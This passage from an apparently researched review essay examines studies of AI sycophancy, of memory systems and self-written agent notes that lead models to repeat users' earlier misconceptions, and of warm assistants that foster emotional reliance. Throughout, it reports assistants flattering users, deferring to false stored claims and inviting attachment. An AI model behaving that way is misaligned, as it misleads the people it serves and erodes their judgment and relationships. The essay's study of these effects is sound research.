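Those experiments compared only approval with disapproval. In the live chats, Cheng and colleagues instructed the critical chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Nobody discussed their quarrel with a neutral chatbot or skipped the chat, so flattery may have hardened people, criticism may have softened them, or both. The researchers left out a neutral version because participants often took neutral replies as approval, which suggests that an assistant can flatter someone just by not objecting.

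It is also unclear who was right in the real quarrels. The researchers deliberately asked about ambiguous situations, such as excluding someone or getting involved in someone else's business, and no crowd judged them. Some participants had surely done nothing wrong. If the critical chatbot persuaded one of them to apologize, it made that person's judgment worse, yet the result would have counted as evidence against flattery.

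People also may not act as they say they will. Participants reported their willingness to apologize minutes after the chat, and nobody followed up to see who did. In the imagined quarrels, participants wrote a message to the other person, which is closer to a measure of behaviour. 75% of the criticized group apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of the flattered group. That is a big difference, but apologizing to an imaginary person is easier than apologizing to a real one. A half-point drop in willingness to repair a real quarrel might mean many fewer apologies or almost no change.

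### Three weeks of flattery

People have far more than one conversation with a pocket assistant. Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues followed people for longer in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, a set of five studies run from January to April 2026. In the longest, 1,364 people in the United States were randomly assigned a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, or no assistant. Those with an assistant had 12 conversations over three weeks about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. All three assistants ran on a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, so none of the effects depended on a recent model.

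On several measures, the sycophantic assistant came closer than the neutral one to matching friends and family. Its users' preference for asking people close to them for personal advice, rather than the AI, was weaker by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale, or 0.19 standard deviations. Participants felt better understood by other people than by the assistant, by 0.56 points in the neutral group but only 0.13 in the sycophantic group.

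People who used the sycophantic assistant were also less satisfied with their real social interactions, at 5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale (0.20 standard deviations), though they did not spend less time with other people. The researchers think the assistant raised the standard by which its users judged everyone else. This fits their finding that satisfaction was more strongly related to how close the AI came to other people in making users feel understood than to how understood the AI made them feel.

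The "more effortful" in the title comes from a separate study of 592 people, who had one conversation each. Those who talked to the sycophantic assistant expected to need more effort (0.18 standard deviations) to make a friend, partner or relative understand the same problem. They were also more likely to feel that they had already talked about it enough (0.26). These were expectations, and nobody observed any later conversations.

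The effects are small, and there are reasons to be cautious about the drop in satisfaction. The researchers had preregistered satisfaction only as an exploratory measure. They also collected it in weekly surveys, while people without an assistant filled in surveys only at the start and end, so the comparison can't show whether the sycophantic assistant lowered satisfaction or the neutral one raised it. Memory between conversations might strengthen the effect, but the assistants in this experiment had none.

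Another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, with 1,099 people, complicates the findings on quarrels. It tested whether their earlier participants had simply come to think worse of the people they were complaining about. After one conversation about a conflict, users of the sycophantic assistant blamed the other person no more than users of the neutral one did, and were no less willing to take that person's perspective. Cheng and colleagues measured something slightly different, since people can feel more in the right without blaming anyone else more. Still, the result raises the suspicion that the critical chatbot produced a good part of Cheng and colleagues' effect.

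### Compared with no advice at all

Conlon and Schwardmann included the comparison that was missing from the quarrel experiments. They gave 1,510 Americans ten decisions each from a pool of 30, most with real money at stake, and asked which way they were leaning. Before making the final choice, people either chatted with an ordinary assistant, chatted with an especially flattering one, or had no chat.

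The ordinary assistant was sycophantic, with 62% of its arguments supporting the user's leaning. Yet the chats moved people who leaned in opposite directions closer together by 0.22 standard deviations, narrowing the gap between them by about a fifth. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had predicted that the chats would push the two sides apart, which should have happened if people took the assistant's arguments at face value. On questions with a correct answer, the chats also made people slightly more accurate. Despite its bias, the assistant brought up considerations that users had missed.

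With the especially flattering assistant, 77% of the arguments supported the user, and the benefit disappeared. People chose much as they would have without any chat. In these decisions, flattery harmed people by depriving them of good advice, but it did not push them to extremes.

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect some flattery and discount it. People who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leaning than others did, which fits that explanation. But flattery is probably easier to discount when the question is how to invest than when it is whether you treated your sister badly. The participants who thought Cheng and colleagues' flattering chatbot was objective presumably didn't discount its flattery much.

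Research on political opinions has found similar results. In experiments that Iyer summarizes, Rathje and colleagues had people discuss subjects such as gun control with GPT-4o. When the researchers told it to validate the user, people's views became 2.68 percentage points more extreme and their certainty rose by 4.04 points. Without that instruction, it did not make views significantly more extreme. The chatbot made people more extreme mainly by selecting facts that supported their views, and validation without facts made no detectable difference. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, too, the balance of arguments predicted people's choices better than compliments did. An assistant that stopped flattering people but still gave one-sided advice might therefore do almost as much harm.

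### How much flattery do people want?

Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three of their assistants, unlabelled and in random order, then asked which one they would most like to keep talking to. Most (54.6%) chose the sycophantic one. People who picked it tended to say it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, but were no more likely than the others to say its advice was the most useful. Those who picked the challenging assistant were more likely to call its advice objective.

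However, users in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment liked the especially flattering assistant slightly less than the ordinary one. The experiments offered different alternatives: Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary assistant was already about as sycophantic as products on the market, while Ibrahim and colleagues used a second step to remove any validation from their neutral assistant's replies, which left it less agreeable than a normal chatbot. It seems that people prefer the usual amount of flattery to none but don't want more.

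Naveed and Fain's results point the same way. They had 200 people discuss policy questions with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini, and another 198 use one for feedback on emails they had written. People found the version that put accuracy first less respectful and less satisfying than the others, but they liked the ordinary version about as much as the two flattering ones. The version made no significant difference to how often people changed their opinions or how good their final emails were. (With around 50 people per version in each study, a modest effect could easily have gone unnoticed.)

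If people do have these preferences, a company has little reason to make its assistant more flattering and some reason not to make it less so. That would fit the flat trend since 2024, and it suggests that in a capability plateau sycophancy would stay roughly at its current level unless companies accepted some loss of approval.

### When validation helps

Some people need to hear that they did nothing wrong. Someone who blames herself for leaving a cruel partner may be mistaken, and "You did what's right for you" would then be kind and accurate. Cheng and colleagues count such a reply as endorsement, just as they count praise for a selfish decision, so their endorsement rate for general advice may partly measure good advice.

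Support can also be worth having for its own sake. In the three-week study, people felt better after talking to the sycophantic assistant than after talking to the others. By the end, however, their emotional well-being was no different from that of the other assistants' users, and they felt no better understood by the people around them than the neutral group did. Support from friends and family is usually associated with lasting benefits of both kinds. The researchers chose topics on which the user was doing something unwise, so that validation would have a downside. An experiment with people who were being too hard on themselves might have turned out differently.

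It may be difficult to remove the harmful part of flattery and keep the rest. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), a questionnaire for grading chatbots' replies, separates several components of flattery. People tended to think well of chatbots that scored high on excitement, but not of those that scored high on obsequiousness, so a company could probably make its chatbot less obsequious without annoying users. But sycophancy on this scale also overlapped with empathy, so some of the qualities that make an assistant seem warm and understanding may also make it too quick to agree.

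## What changes when the assistant remembers its user?

The chatbots in the quarrel experiments had only the information people gave them in one conversation. Even the assistants that people used for three weeks kept nothing between conversations. A pocket assistant starts each conversation with notes about its user. In most tests, giving a model such notes makes it agree with the user more, so flattery could get worse during a capability plateau as assistants keep notes on more people.

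### How a remark becomes a note

Memory software does three jobs, which Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, call extraction, retrieval and formatting. Extraction condenses past conversations into short statements about the user. When a new message arrives, retrieval picks out the statements that seem related to it, and formatting adds them to the model's input. Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MemSyco-Bench*, express the process in formulas, which in plain words are:

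memory = Extract(past conversations)

retrieved notes = Retrieve(new message, memory)

answer = Generate(new message, retrieved notes)

The past conversations appear only in the first line. If extraction leaves something out, the model can't recover it later.

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that many commercial assistants add their whole list of notes about the user to the system prompt of every new conversation, instead of retrieving only the relevant ones.

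Users rarely choose what goes on the list. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, studied the chat histories of 80 ChatGPT users, which contained 2,050 saved memories. Only 4% followed a request to remember something. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) reports almost the same share, 4.64%, for 7,051 memory updates, and contrasts it with OpenAI's assurance to users that "You're in control of what ChatGPT remembers". (Users can view and delete memories, and OpenAI does disclose that ChatGPT may save details unasked.)

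About half of the memories that Dash and colleagues studied contained psychological information, mostly wishes and goals. One recorded that a user sometimes felt lonely despite having friends and family. Most memories were faithful to what people had written, but some were guesses. After one user asked for "bands like Nirvana", ChatGPT stored "User likes Nirvana" without marking it as a guess.

Software that does search its notes usually compares meanings. It converts each text into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings, and fetches the notes closest to the new message. In *OP-Bench*, memory systems fetched many notes even for questions unrelated to anything the user had discussed. The models then gave the notes, relative to their length, more than twice as much weight as the question.

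### One opinion, seven months later

Suppose a user planning a trip to China says she learned at school that the Great Wall is visible from space with the naked eye. The assistant corrects her. The memory software, which relies mainly on the user's messages, stores "User believes the Great Wall can be seen from space" and leaves out the correction.

In October she is writing a quiz for an office party and asks whether the Great Wall can be seen from space. She has forgotten the earlier conversation and gives no opinion. But her question closely matches the note, so the software retrieves the note and passes it to the model with the question. If the model follows the note, it will repeat her old mistake, and she will take the answer for independent confirmation.

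The example is invented, but the question and the schoolroom memory come from Xiang and colleagues, who tested models on many similar cases. Without memory, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 74% of the questions correctly. With each of seven memory systems, it answered between 56% and 63% correctly. The share of answers that followed the misleading memory rose from 19% to between 32% and 43%. *OP-Bench* contains a similar test, in which GPT-4o-mini's score for resisting false claims fell from 81 out of 100 to between 38 and 44.

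Better search would not solve the whole problem. Xiang and colleagues examined the mistakes a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, made with three of the memory systems. They found that in 61% to 62% of these mistakes, the software had retrieved the relevant memory but the model misused it.

A model can defer to a note even when the user has expressed no view. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) offers an explanation. It reports that models also revise their answers in response to claims from outside sources, and that they defer to users even when there is no approval to win. On this account, factual sycophancy comes from a useful habit of updating on whatever is in the conversation, which leads models to give a user's claim more weight than its evidence deserves. They could give a stored claim too much weight in the same way. Suppressing the habit might also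 make the assistant disregard things it should take into account, such as a change of plan.

### Two weeks of real conversations

In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) tested models with real chat histories. For two weeks, 38 students at American colleges used a chatbot based on GPT 4.1 Mini for whatever they would normally ask an AI, sending an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then gave five models ten disputes adapted from r/AmITheAsshole posts whose readers had blamed the poster. Each model replied without any context, with a student's chat history, and with a short memory profile based on that history. They counted a reply as sycophantic only if it never suggested that the user had done something wrong.

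| Model | Sycophantic replies, no context | Change with chat history (points) | Change with memory profile (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |

GPT 5.1, the newest of the five, became no more agreeable with either kind of context, so the effect isn't inevitable. Llama 4 Scout showed the effect with histories but not with profiles, possibly because it wrote poor profiles. Its results are also less reliable, because it produced gibberish when given many of the long histories and the researchers had to exclude those cases.

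A profile contains less information than the history behind it, yet it had a much bigger effect on three of the models. Jain and colleagues suspect this is because the profile came with an instruction to personalize. Agreement also rose when they gave the models long conversations containing nothing about any student, by 5 points for GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini and 15 for Llama. Some of what looks like favouritism toward a familiar user may just be an effect of a long prompt.

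Political mirroring depended on how accurately the model could infer the user's politics. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini explained policies on subjects such as immigration and taxes, and the students rated how closely each explanation matched their own views on a four-point scale. Adding a student's history made no significant difference on average. But when a model could infer a student's politics very accurately, its explanations were rated a quarter to half a point closer to the student's views. I expect this kind of sycophancy to grow most as histories lengthen, because models will have more to infer from, but two weeks of data can't confirm that.

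### How bad is it?

The most alarming figure comes from Pulipaka and colleagues, who found that the median model failed 97.8% of tests for sycophancy caused by memory. This is weak evidence of how often the problem occurs in everyday use, because the researchers used a search program to find combinations of notes and questions that made models fail, then kept those that also made other models fail. They also ran each test three times and counted it as failed if any of the three answers was bad.

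The differences between models are more informative. GPT-5.2 failed 59% of the tests, while three of the 18 models failed all of them. In the two model families where Pulipaka and colleagues compared sizes, the larger model did little better than the smaller one.

They also tried withholding notes that weren't similar enough to the question. A strict filter cut sycophancy failures from 88% to 14%, but raised failures on questions that called for memory from 20% to 97%. It reduced flattery mostly because the assistant could seldom use its memory.

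### Corrections that never reach the notes

Bensal and colleagues found a more promising place to intervene. They simulated conversations in which a user voiced a misconception, then asked a model a question to which the misconception implied a wrong answer. Each model answered with the whole conversation in its context and, separately, with only the notes that a commercial memory system had made from it. Among the questions each model had answered correctly with no history, the researchers counted how often it switched to the user's mistaken answer.

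On moral dilemmas with a widely agreed answer, Claude Sonnet 4.6 switched its answer 1.6% of the time when it had the conversation and 40.2% when it had notes from a system called Mem0. The effect was much smaller on science and medicine, where GPT-5.2 went from 1.1% to 3.5%. Both the conversation and the notes contained the user's mistaken view, so its presence can't explain the gap. The notes left out the rest of the conversation, including anything the assistant had said against that view.

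An assistant that pushes back when a user makes a mistake can protect its later answers, if the memory system keeps the disagreement. With a memory system called Zep, models later adopted the user's mistake on the moral questions 24.8% of the time if the assistant had supported it and 15.7% if the assistant had pushed back. With another system, Mem0, pushback made almost no difference (43.7% after support and 42.1% after pushback), but the rate fell to 6.9% when the user also admitted the error.

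Bensal and colleagues then made Mem0 process the assistant's messages as well as the user's, which cut the rate from 41.0% to 20.3%. Replacing the notes with a short summary of what each side had said cut the rate to 12.8%. Neither change made the system worse at recalling facts. Warning the model that memories might contain misconceptions helped less, leaving the rate at 26.5%.

Both fixes are still rough. To get the assistant's messages into Mem0, the researchers labelled them as the user's, so Mem0 often recorded the assistant's corrections as the user's beliefs. The summaries could not be updated, so contradictions would build up over the years. But both fixes change the software around the model, so they would be just as available during a plateau.

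Memory also made models more accurate when the user had been right. With notes from Mem0, models corrected about 87% of the moral answers they had first got wrong.

### Agents that write their own notes

Some agents write and revise their own notes as they work, which can turn a single concession into a standing rule. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who insists that throwing belongings away is never right and wants to catalogue and keep everything, a method the user calls Sentimental Archiving. The agent writes this preference into its profile of the user. When the user starts a new conversation and asks for a decluttering guide for a client, without mentioning the method, the agent tells the client to catalogue every item.

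Mao and colleagues ran 1,600 such tasks on 16 models and two agent systems. In the second conversation, the agent could access the first only through notes it had written. Later answers relied on the user's claim in 68.1% of runs where the agent had saved it and 35.6% where it had not. Saving wasn't randomized, so an agent that saved a claim may have been readier to accept it anyway. But the gap was still 28.4 percentage points when the researchers compared runs of the same task.

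An assistant often changes a user's claim when it writes the claim down. In 38.8% of Mao and colleagues' runs, the note stated the claim with more authority than the user had, for example by turning an opinion into a settled fact or a procedure. In a quarter of runs, the note left out that the claim came from the user. The next conversation starts from the note alone, without the user's "I think" or any doubts the assistant raised. Mao and colleagues tested only one later conversation, so they didn't measure how long the influence lasts, but a note doesn't fade the way a person's memory does.

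Newer models did much better overall. On one of the agent systems, the failure rate fell from 70.8% for GPT-5.5 to 15.2% for GPT-6-Sol. But the latest models in four families still failed more often with a claim saved in their notes (40.8%) than without one (16.8%).

Taking a claim back in conversation barely helped. For MiniMax-M3 on one agent system, it reduced failures from 36.3% to 33.6%, while asking the agent to correct or delete the note reduced them to 30.3%. This seems to conflict with Bensal and colleagues' finding that admitting an error was very effective. The results probably differ because Bensal and colleagues' users admitted the error before the software had extracted its notes, whereas Mao and colleagues' users took the claim back after the agent had written it down. But users can delete a note only if they know it exists, and most ChatGPT memories were saved without their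 asking.

### Why trials with people have found less

Notes that change a model's answers so much might change its users too. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) randomly assigned 992 people to an assistant that remembered their earlier conversations, one that had their answers to a long questionnaire, or one that had no information about them. Each person talked to their assistant about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days.

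People clearly noticed the personalization, but those whose assistant had memory grew no closer to it than the others did. When judging the assistant's ideas for using a household object, they also accepted no more of the impossible ones. Exploratory analyses found that they accepted slightly more of the plausible ones (0.17 standard deviations) and that the number of personal details they shared rose a little faster. Other trials had similar results. Akbulut and colleagues cite one in which tailoring political arguments to each person made the arguments little more persuasive. In *MEM-STRESS* (2026), a field study of a stress-management chatbot that remembered data from its users' wearables, people liked the memory but showed no significant difference in how much distress they expressed.

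These findings are compatible with the benchmarks because the benchmarks measure what models write, while the trials measure how people feel and act. Readers may discount a more agreeable answer, as Conlon and Schwardmann's participants seemed to do. The household-object task also gave memory little chance to cause sycophancy, because it didn't involve any beliefs the users had stated. A closer test would be to ask people factual questions on which the opinions stored in the assistant's memory were wrong, then check whether they accepted its answers.

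The kind of memory may also matter. Akbulut and colleagues' assistant worked from summaries of whole conversations, and summaries produced the least sycophancy in Bensal and colleagues' tests. Akbulut and colleagues also instructed their assistant not to escalate the emotional tone, after it sometimes did so in a pilot. A commercial assistant that stores isolated remarks and is instructed to be engaging might affect people more.

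Finally, the trial lasted only five days. Closeness rose from session to session in all three groups, so any extra effect of memory would have had to appear quickly to stand out from that rise. The trial was also too short for a failure like the one with the Great Wall, which depends on users forgetting what they once told the assistant.

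## How does emotional reliance on an assistant form?

In the five-day trial of memory in assistants, participants grew closer to their assistant in every group, including the one whose assistant had no memory. People can warm to an assistant that keeps no record of them, and often they didn't open the app for company.

*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) argues that emotional support from AI usually starts by accident, during another task. Someone asking for help with a tense email complains about the colleague who will receive it, or someone preparing questions for a doctor admits to being frightened. The assistant replies more kindly than the user expected, and the next time something goes wrong, the user may confide in it without needing help with a task. Shi and colleagues compare this to friendships at work, where people collaborate first and confide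 later. An assistant is also available at two in the morning, and users needn't worry about burdening it.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,028 British adults, in which 33% had turned to AI for company, social contact or emotional support in the previous twelve months, and 4% did so daily. Of these people, 68% had used a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT, and only 5% had used a product designed for companionship. *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship* (Lindahl, 2026) reports that many users of general-purpose chatbots turn to them for support within a few days, sometimes without meaning to. The Carnegie Mellon team is using court documents to reconstruct how these bonds form, because conversations are private and researchers seldom see how a bond began.

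Users may not notice the change. *Attachment Styles and AI Chatbot Interactions* (2026) cites a study in which chat logs showed that 92.9% of students had treated a chatbot as a companion at some point, while 11.8% said they used AI for companionship. The study's definition of companionship may be too broad, since it covers nearly everyone. None of these figures shows how the conversations started, and some people surely open ChatGPT because they are lonely.

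### Five strengths of warmth

To find out how much the assistant's manner contributes, Kirk and colleagues built one whose warmth they could turn up and down. A language model converts the text it reads into long lists of numbers, called activations, and processes them in layers before it produces a word. The researchers trained another list of numbers, v, called a steering vector, and added it at one of the middle layers:

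steered activations = original activations + λv

When λ (lambda) was above zero, the model became more relationship-seeking, meaning that it invited a bond by joking, claiming to have feelings and experiences, and showing a personal interest in the user. When λ was below zero, it became formal and distant. The researchers used five values of λ, from −1 to +1 in steps of 0.5, on Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta. They steered the model instead of describing the manner in the system prompt, which would have been simpler, because users can get a model to abandon its instructions. When simulated users asked for a different manner, prompted models shifted by about 4 points on a ten-point scale, while the steered model shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

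In the main trial, the 2,028 adults agreed to talk to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Each person was randomly assigned a strength, a topic (personal matters or UK policy), and an assistant with or without notes on their earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later.

The table shows the difference between people with warm assistants (λ above zero) and people with cold ones (λ below zero) in the four-week trial. All scales run from 0 to 100.

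| Rating | Warm minus cold |
|---|---|
| How engaging the assistant was | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
| Seeing it as a friend rather than a tool | +14.5 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

Warmth made people feel closer to the assistant without making it more useful. In the first session, people rated the warm assistants 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people had tired a little of the warm assistants and grown to like the cold ones. A company that tunes its model on reactions to single conversations would therefore overestimate how much warmth its users want in the long run.

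Even at first, engagement, attachment and the wish for future companionship all peaked at a λ of 0.5, short of the warmest setting, and people liked the warmest version less. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. The median 2025 model matched a λ of 0.28, and companies could reach 0.5 with a little more tuning and no gain in capability. The trial produced its effects with a model far smaller than the leading ones, so a capability plateau would not prevent this kind of bond.

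Steering the model toward warmth also made it more sycophantic. On standard tests, sycophancy rose from 36.9% at a λ of −1.5 to 88.6% at +1.5, though the models participants used covered a slightly narrower range of λ. Some of the apparent effect of warmth may therefore be due to flattery.

Memory, by contrast, had little effect. People noticed it easily, but it didn't make the assistant more engaging or change their well-being. It made the assistant seem slightly more like a friend (3 points) and AI in general seem slightly more conscious (4.5 points). Warmth may already make people feel known. Among people whose assistant had no memory, those with a warm assistant rated how well it remembered them 13 points higher than those with a cold one did.

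### Liking and wanting

Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure an activity gives, from wanting, the urge to do it again. The two normally rise and fall together, so when a television series gets dull, people lose the urge to watch it. In addiction, the two can separate, so that a gambler gets little pleasure from a slot machine but still feels a strong urge to play. A growing gap between wanting and liking suggests dependence because boredom no longer leads the person to stop.

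Kirk and colleagues found signs of such a gap. While the warm assistants were becoming less engaging, sadness at the end of each week's conversations rose in every group, and rose faster among people with warm assistants. When the study ended, participants could spend some of their own time saying goodbye to their assistant, and 44% did. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high as in the study where people had a single conversation, although the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two studies. Warm assistants also increased people's interest in future AI companionship, an effect that a single warm conversation did not have a month later.

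Such a gap can be harmless, as in a good marriage, where the excitement fades and the attachment deepens but the couple still benefit from the relationship. In this trial, though, people felt less understood by the assistant each week, and the decline was steeper with warm assistants. Warm assistants improved people's mood immediately after a conversation, but this effect shrank over the weeks. By the end of the month, they had made no detectable difference to emotional health (a combined score for depression, anxiety and well-being) or social health (a combined score for loneliness and social connection).

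The evidence about wanting is weaker than the evidence about liking. Most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when both the conversations and a paid daily task were ending. The ending may explain much of the rise, but it can't explain why people with warm assistants were sadder, since the study ended for everyone. The difference in how fast sadness rose was also only just statistically significant.

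When the researchers sorted participants by how their own ratings had changed, 23% had come to want the assistant more while liking it less. This happened to roughly 25% of people with warm assistants and 21% of people with cold ones, or one extra case for every 23 people given a warm assistant. Most of these participants would probably have shown the same pattern with a cold assistant, so the 23% figure is not the share of people who became dependent. The effect was larger when a warm assistant also discussed personal matters, as a pocket assistant would, with one extra case for every 11 people.

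Reliance depended at least as much on the subject of the conversations as on the assistant's warmth. People who discussed personal matters scored 8.6 points higher than those who discussed policy on a measure of reliance, which covered wanting to bring problems to the assistant between sessions and acting on what it had told them. Warmth added only 2.7 points. The gap between the personal and policy groups widened from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth. If Shi and colleagues are right that people drift into personal conversations by accident, that drift may create more reliance than the assistant's warmth does.

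People who discussed personal matters also finished the month in slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. A rough comparison with the single-conversation study suggests that the personal conversations did no harm and that discussing policy for half an hour a week did some good.

### A month with ChatGPT

Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI ran a similar experiment on a real product in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025). They asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined a format (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) with a type of topic (personal, non-personal or whatever the person liked). They measured loneliness, socializing with other people,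 emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, meaning compulsive use with bad consequences.

The revised version of *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports that the assigned conditions had no significant effect on any of the four. The first version had reported several small effects. For example, people assigned to personal topics scored 0.06 points lower on emotional dependence, on a scale from 1 to 5, than people who chose their own topics. But the researchers got that result by holding constant how long people talked, which the conditions themselves changed. People with the expressive voice averaged 6.2 minutes a day, and those with text averaged 4.4. Holding constant something the treatment changed can create a difference between groups that the treatment didn't cause, or hide one that it did.

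People spent an average of about five minutes a day talking to the assistant, but individuals ranged from one minute to almost 28. Those who chose to talk longest ended the month lonelier and more dependent, with more problematic use and less socializing.

This is a correlation, even though it comes from a randomized trial, because the trial didn't assign how long each person used ChatGPT. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely or dependent each person was at the start, which helps, but they couldn't adjust for everything that happened afterward. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might talk to ChatGPT more and also feel lonelier in the fourth, even if the conversations were a comfort. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether ChatGPT caused the slight fall in loneliness and socializing across all conditions.

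### Choosing the assistant over the sister

Participants said at the start and end of the same trial whether they would rather talk to a human or an AI about personal issues. Shi and colleagues report that among those assigned to personal topics, the preference for humans fell by 10.3% and the preference for AI rose by 11.6%. Among those who chose their own topics, the changes were 5.4% and 9.5%. Preferences hardly changed among people assigned to non-personal topics.

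People grew readier to confide in ChatGPT without scoring higher on dependence, and in the paper's first version they even scored slightly lower. The dependence scale measures distress at being apart from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it, while the preference question measures whom a person would choose. A woman who used to phone her sister after a bad day might now type it all out to ChatGPT instead, yet not mind if it went down for an evening. She has learned that it handles this kind of conversation well, which people who spent the month on the history of technology had no chance to learn.

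Her friendships could still suffer, because people make and keep friends partly by confiding in them. Shi and colleagues use the term path dependence for the process in which each good experience makes the same choice more likely next time and the alternative more of an effort. They expect the pull toward the assistant to be stronger than the pull toward any one human confidant, because the assistant is never busy or distracted, as her sister sometimes is. A dependence questionnaire could fail to detect any of this.

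The comparison with non-personal topics suggests that the preference didn't shift simply because a month had passed or because people had got used to ChatGPT. But Shi and colleagues report only the change within each group, with no statistical test of the difference between groups. They also didn't record whom participants confided in afterwards, and the assigned topics made no significant difference to how much participants socialized.

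The trial also tests only half of the argument, because people in the personal group didn't start talking about personal matters by accident. The researchers gave them prompts, such as reflecting on what they were most grateful for. The group that chose its own topics is more informative here. No one asked them to bring up their private lives, but their preferences still moved toward AI. The three-week study of sycophantic assistants similarly found a weaker preference for taking personal problems to friends and family.

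### When the companion changes

People may discover how much they rely on an assistant only when its maker alters it. In February 2023, the company behind the companion app Replika abruptly removed erotic role-play after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about minors. Some adult users felt romantically rejected. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which users found colder.

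Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues compared 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after each change. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports that the share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% in the Replika forum and from 20% to 33% in the ChatGPT forum. Users wrote that their chatbot was gone or had become someone else. Of the posts expressing this kind of loss, about 20% for Replika and 15% for ChatGPT also mentioned mental health, with words such as "depressed" or "can't cope". These words are not diagnoses, and people who post in a forum about a chatbot are likely to be among its keenest users.

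Grief explained only part of the anger over GPT-4o's removal. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 posts on X from the campaign to bring the model back. About 27% expressed attachment to it as a companion and 13% concerned its place in the writer's work; some did both. Many people objected mainly to having no say. "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," one wrote. Lai concludes that taking away the choice helped turn private complaints into a collective protest. The posts came from only 381 accounts, and people writing for an audience may exaggerate, so the posts can't show how common grief or anger at having no say was among users.

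When OpenAI finally removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, it did so more gently, giving 15 days' notice and pointing users to new controls for warmth and enthusiasm. It also said that feedback from GPT-4o's admirers had shaped the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. But GPT-5.1 was gone by March 11, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, so anyone who had chosen it as a replacement had to move again within four weeks. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *"Death" of a Chatbot*, found that no platform had deliberately designed an ending for these relationships. After the companion app Soulmate shut down, according to research that Lai cites, people who thought of their companion as portable tried to recreate it on another service, while those who thought it belonged to the app mourned it as dead.

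These losses would continue during a capability plateau. Companies would still change an assistant's tone, drop versions that cost too much to run and respond to regulators. Replika's users felt they had lost their companions because the company deleted a feature, and no better model was involved. De Freitas doesn't think attachment to an AI is a problem in itself and believes it can make people more resilient, but he worries that it leaves them open to emotional harm from a company's decisions.

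### Attachment, addiction or neither?

Psychologists use "attachment" and "addiction" more strictly than most people do. In classic attachment theory, a person who is attached to someone wants to stay close to them, turns to them when upset, feels distress at separation, and uses them as a "secure base" that gives the person confidence to explore the world. A habit is an addiction only if the person has lost control over it and it crowds out other parts of life or continues despite real harm.

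Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues reviewed 12 studies of people's bonds with robots and chatbots in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*. They concluded that the bonds could matter a great deal to people, but that the studies established neither true attachment nor a distinct addiction, according to Dolan (2026) in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*. Researchers often fail to distinguish between liking a chatbot, sensing a social presence in it and relying on it for reassurance. A definition quoted in *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a review of research on problematic AI use, also confuses addiction with attachment by describing addiction to generative AI as an excessive attachment that is difficult to stop. Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming "AIholic"*, had already questioned whether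 "ChatGPT addiction" is a sound concept.

The sceptics' review also has weaknesses. The sceptics had lost the records of their original search and had to reconstruct the set of studies, which they don't claim is complete. The review covers only twelve studies, and some of those concern physical robots. Even if the existing studies don't establish attachment, that doesn't show that people aren't attached.

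De Freitas, by contrast, argues that attachment theory is the right framework, according to HBS AI Institute's *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions*. He argues that people attach unusually strongly to companions because they respond instantly, affirm steadily and seldom reject anyone. In one study, Replika users reported feeling closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member. But users of a general-purpose assistant ranked it below their human relationships, the institute notes, so his argument applies less well to the average pocket assistant.

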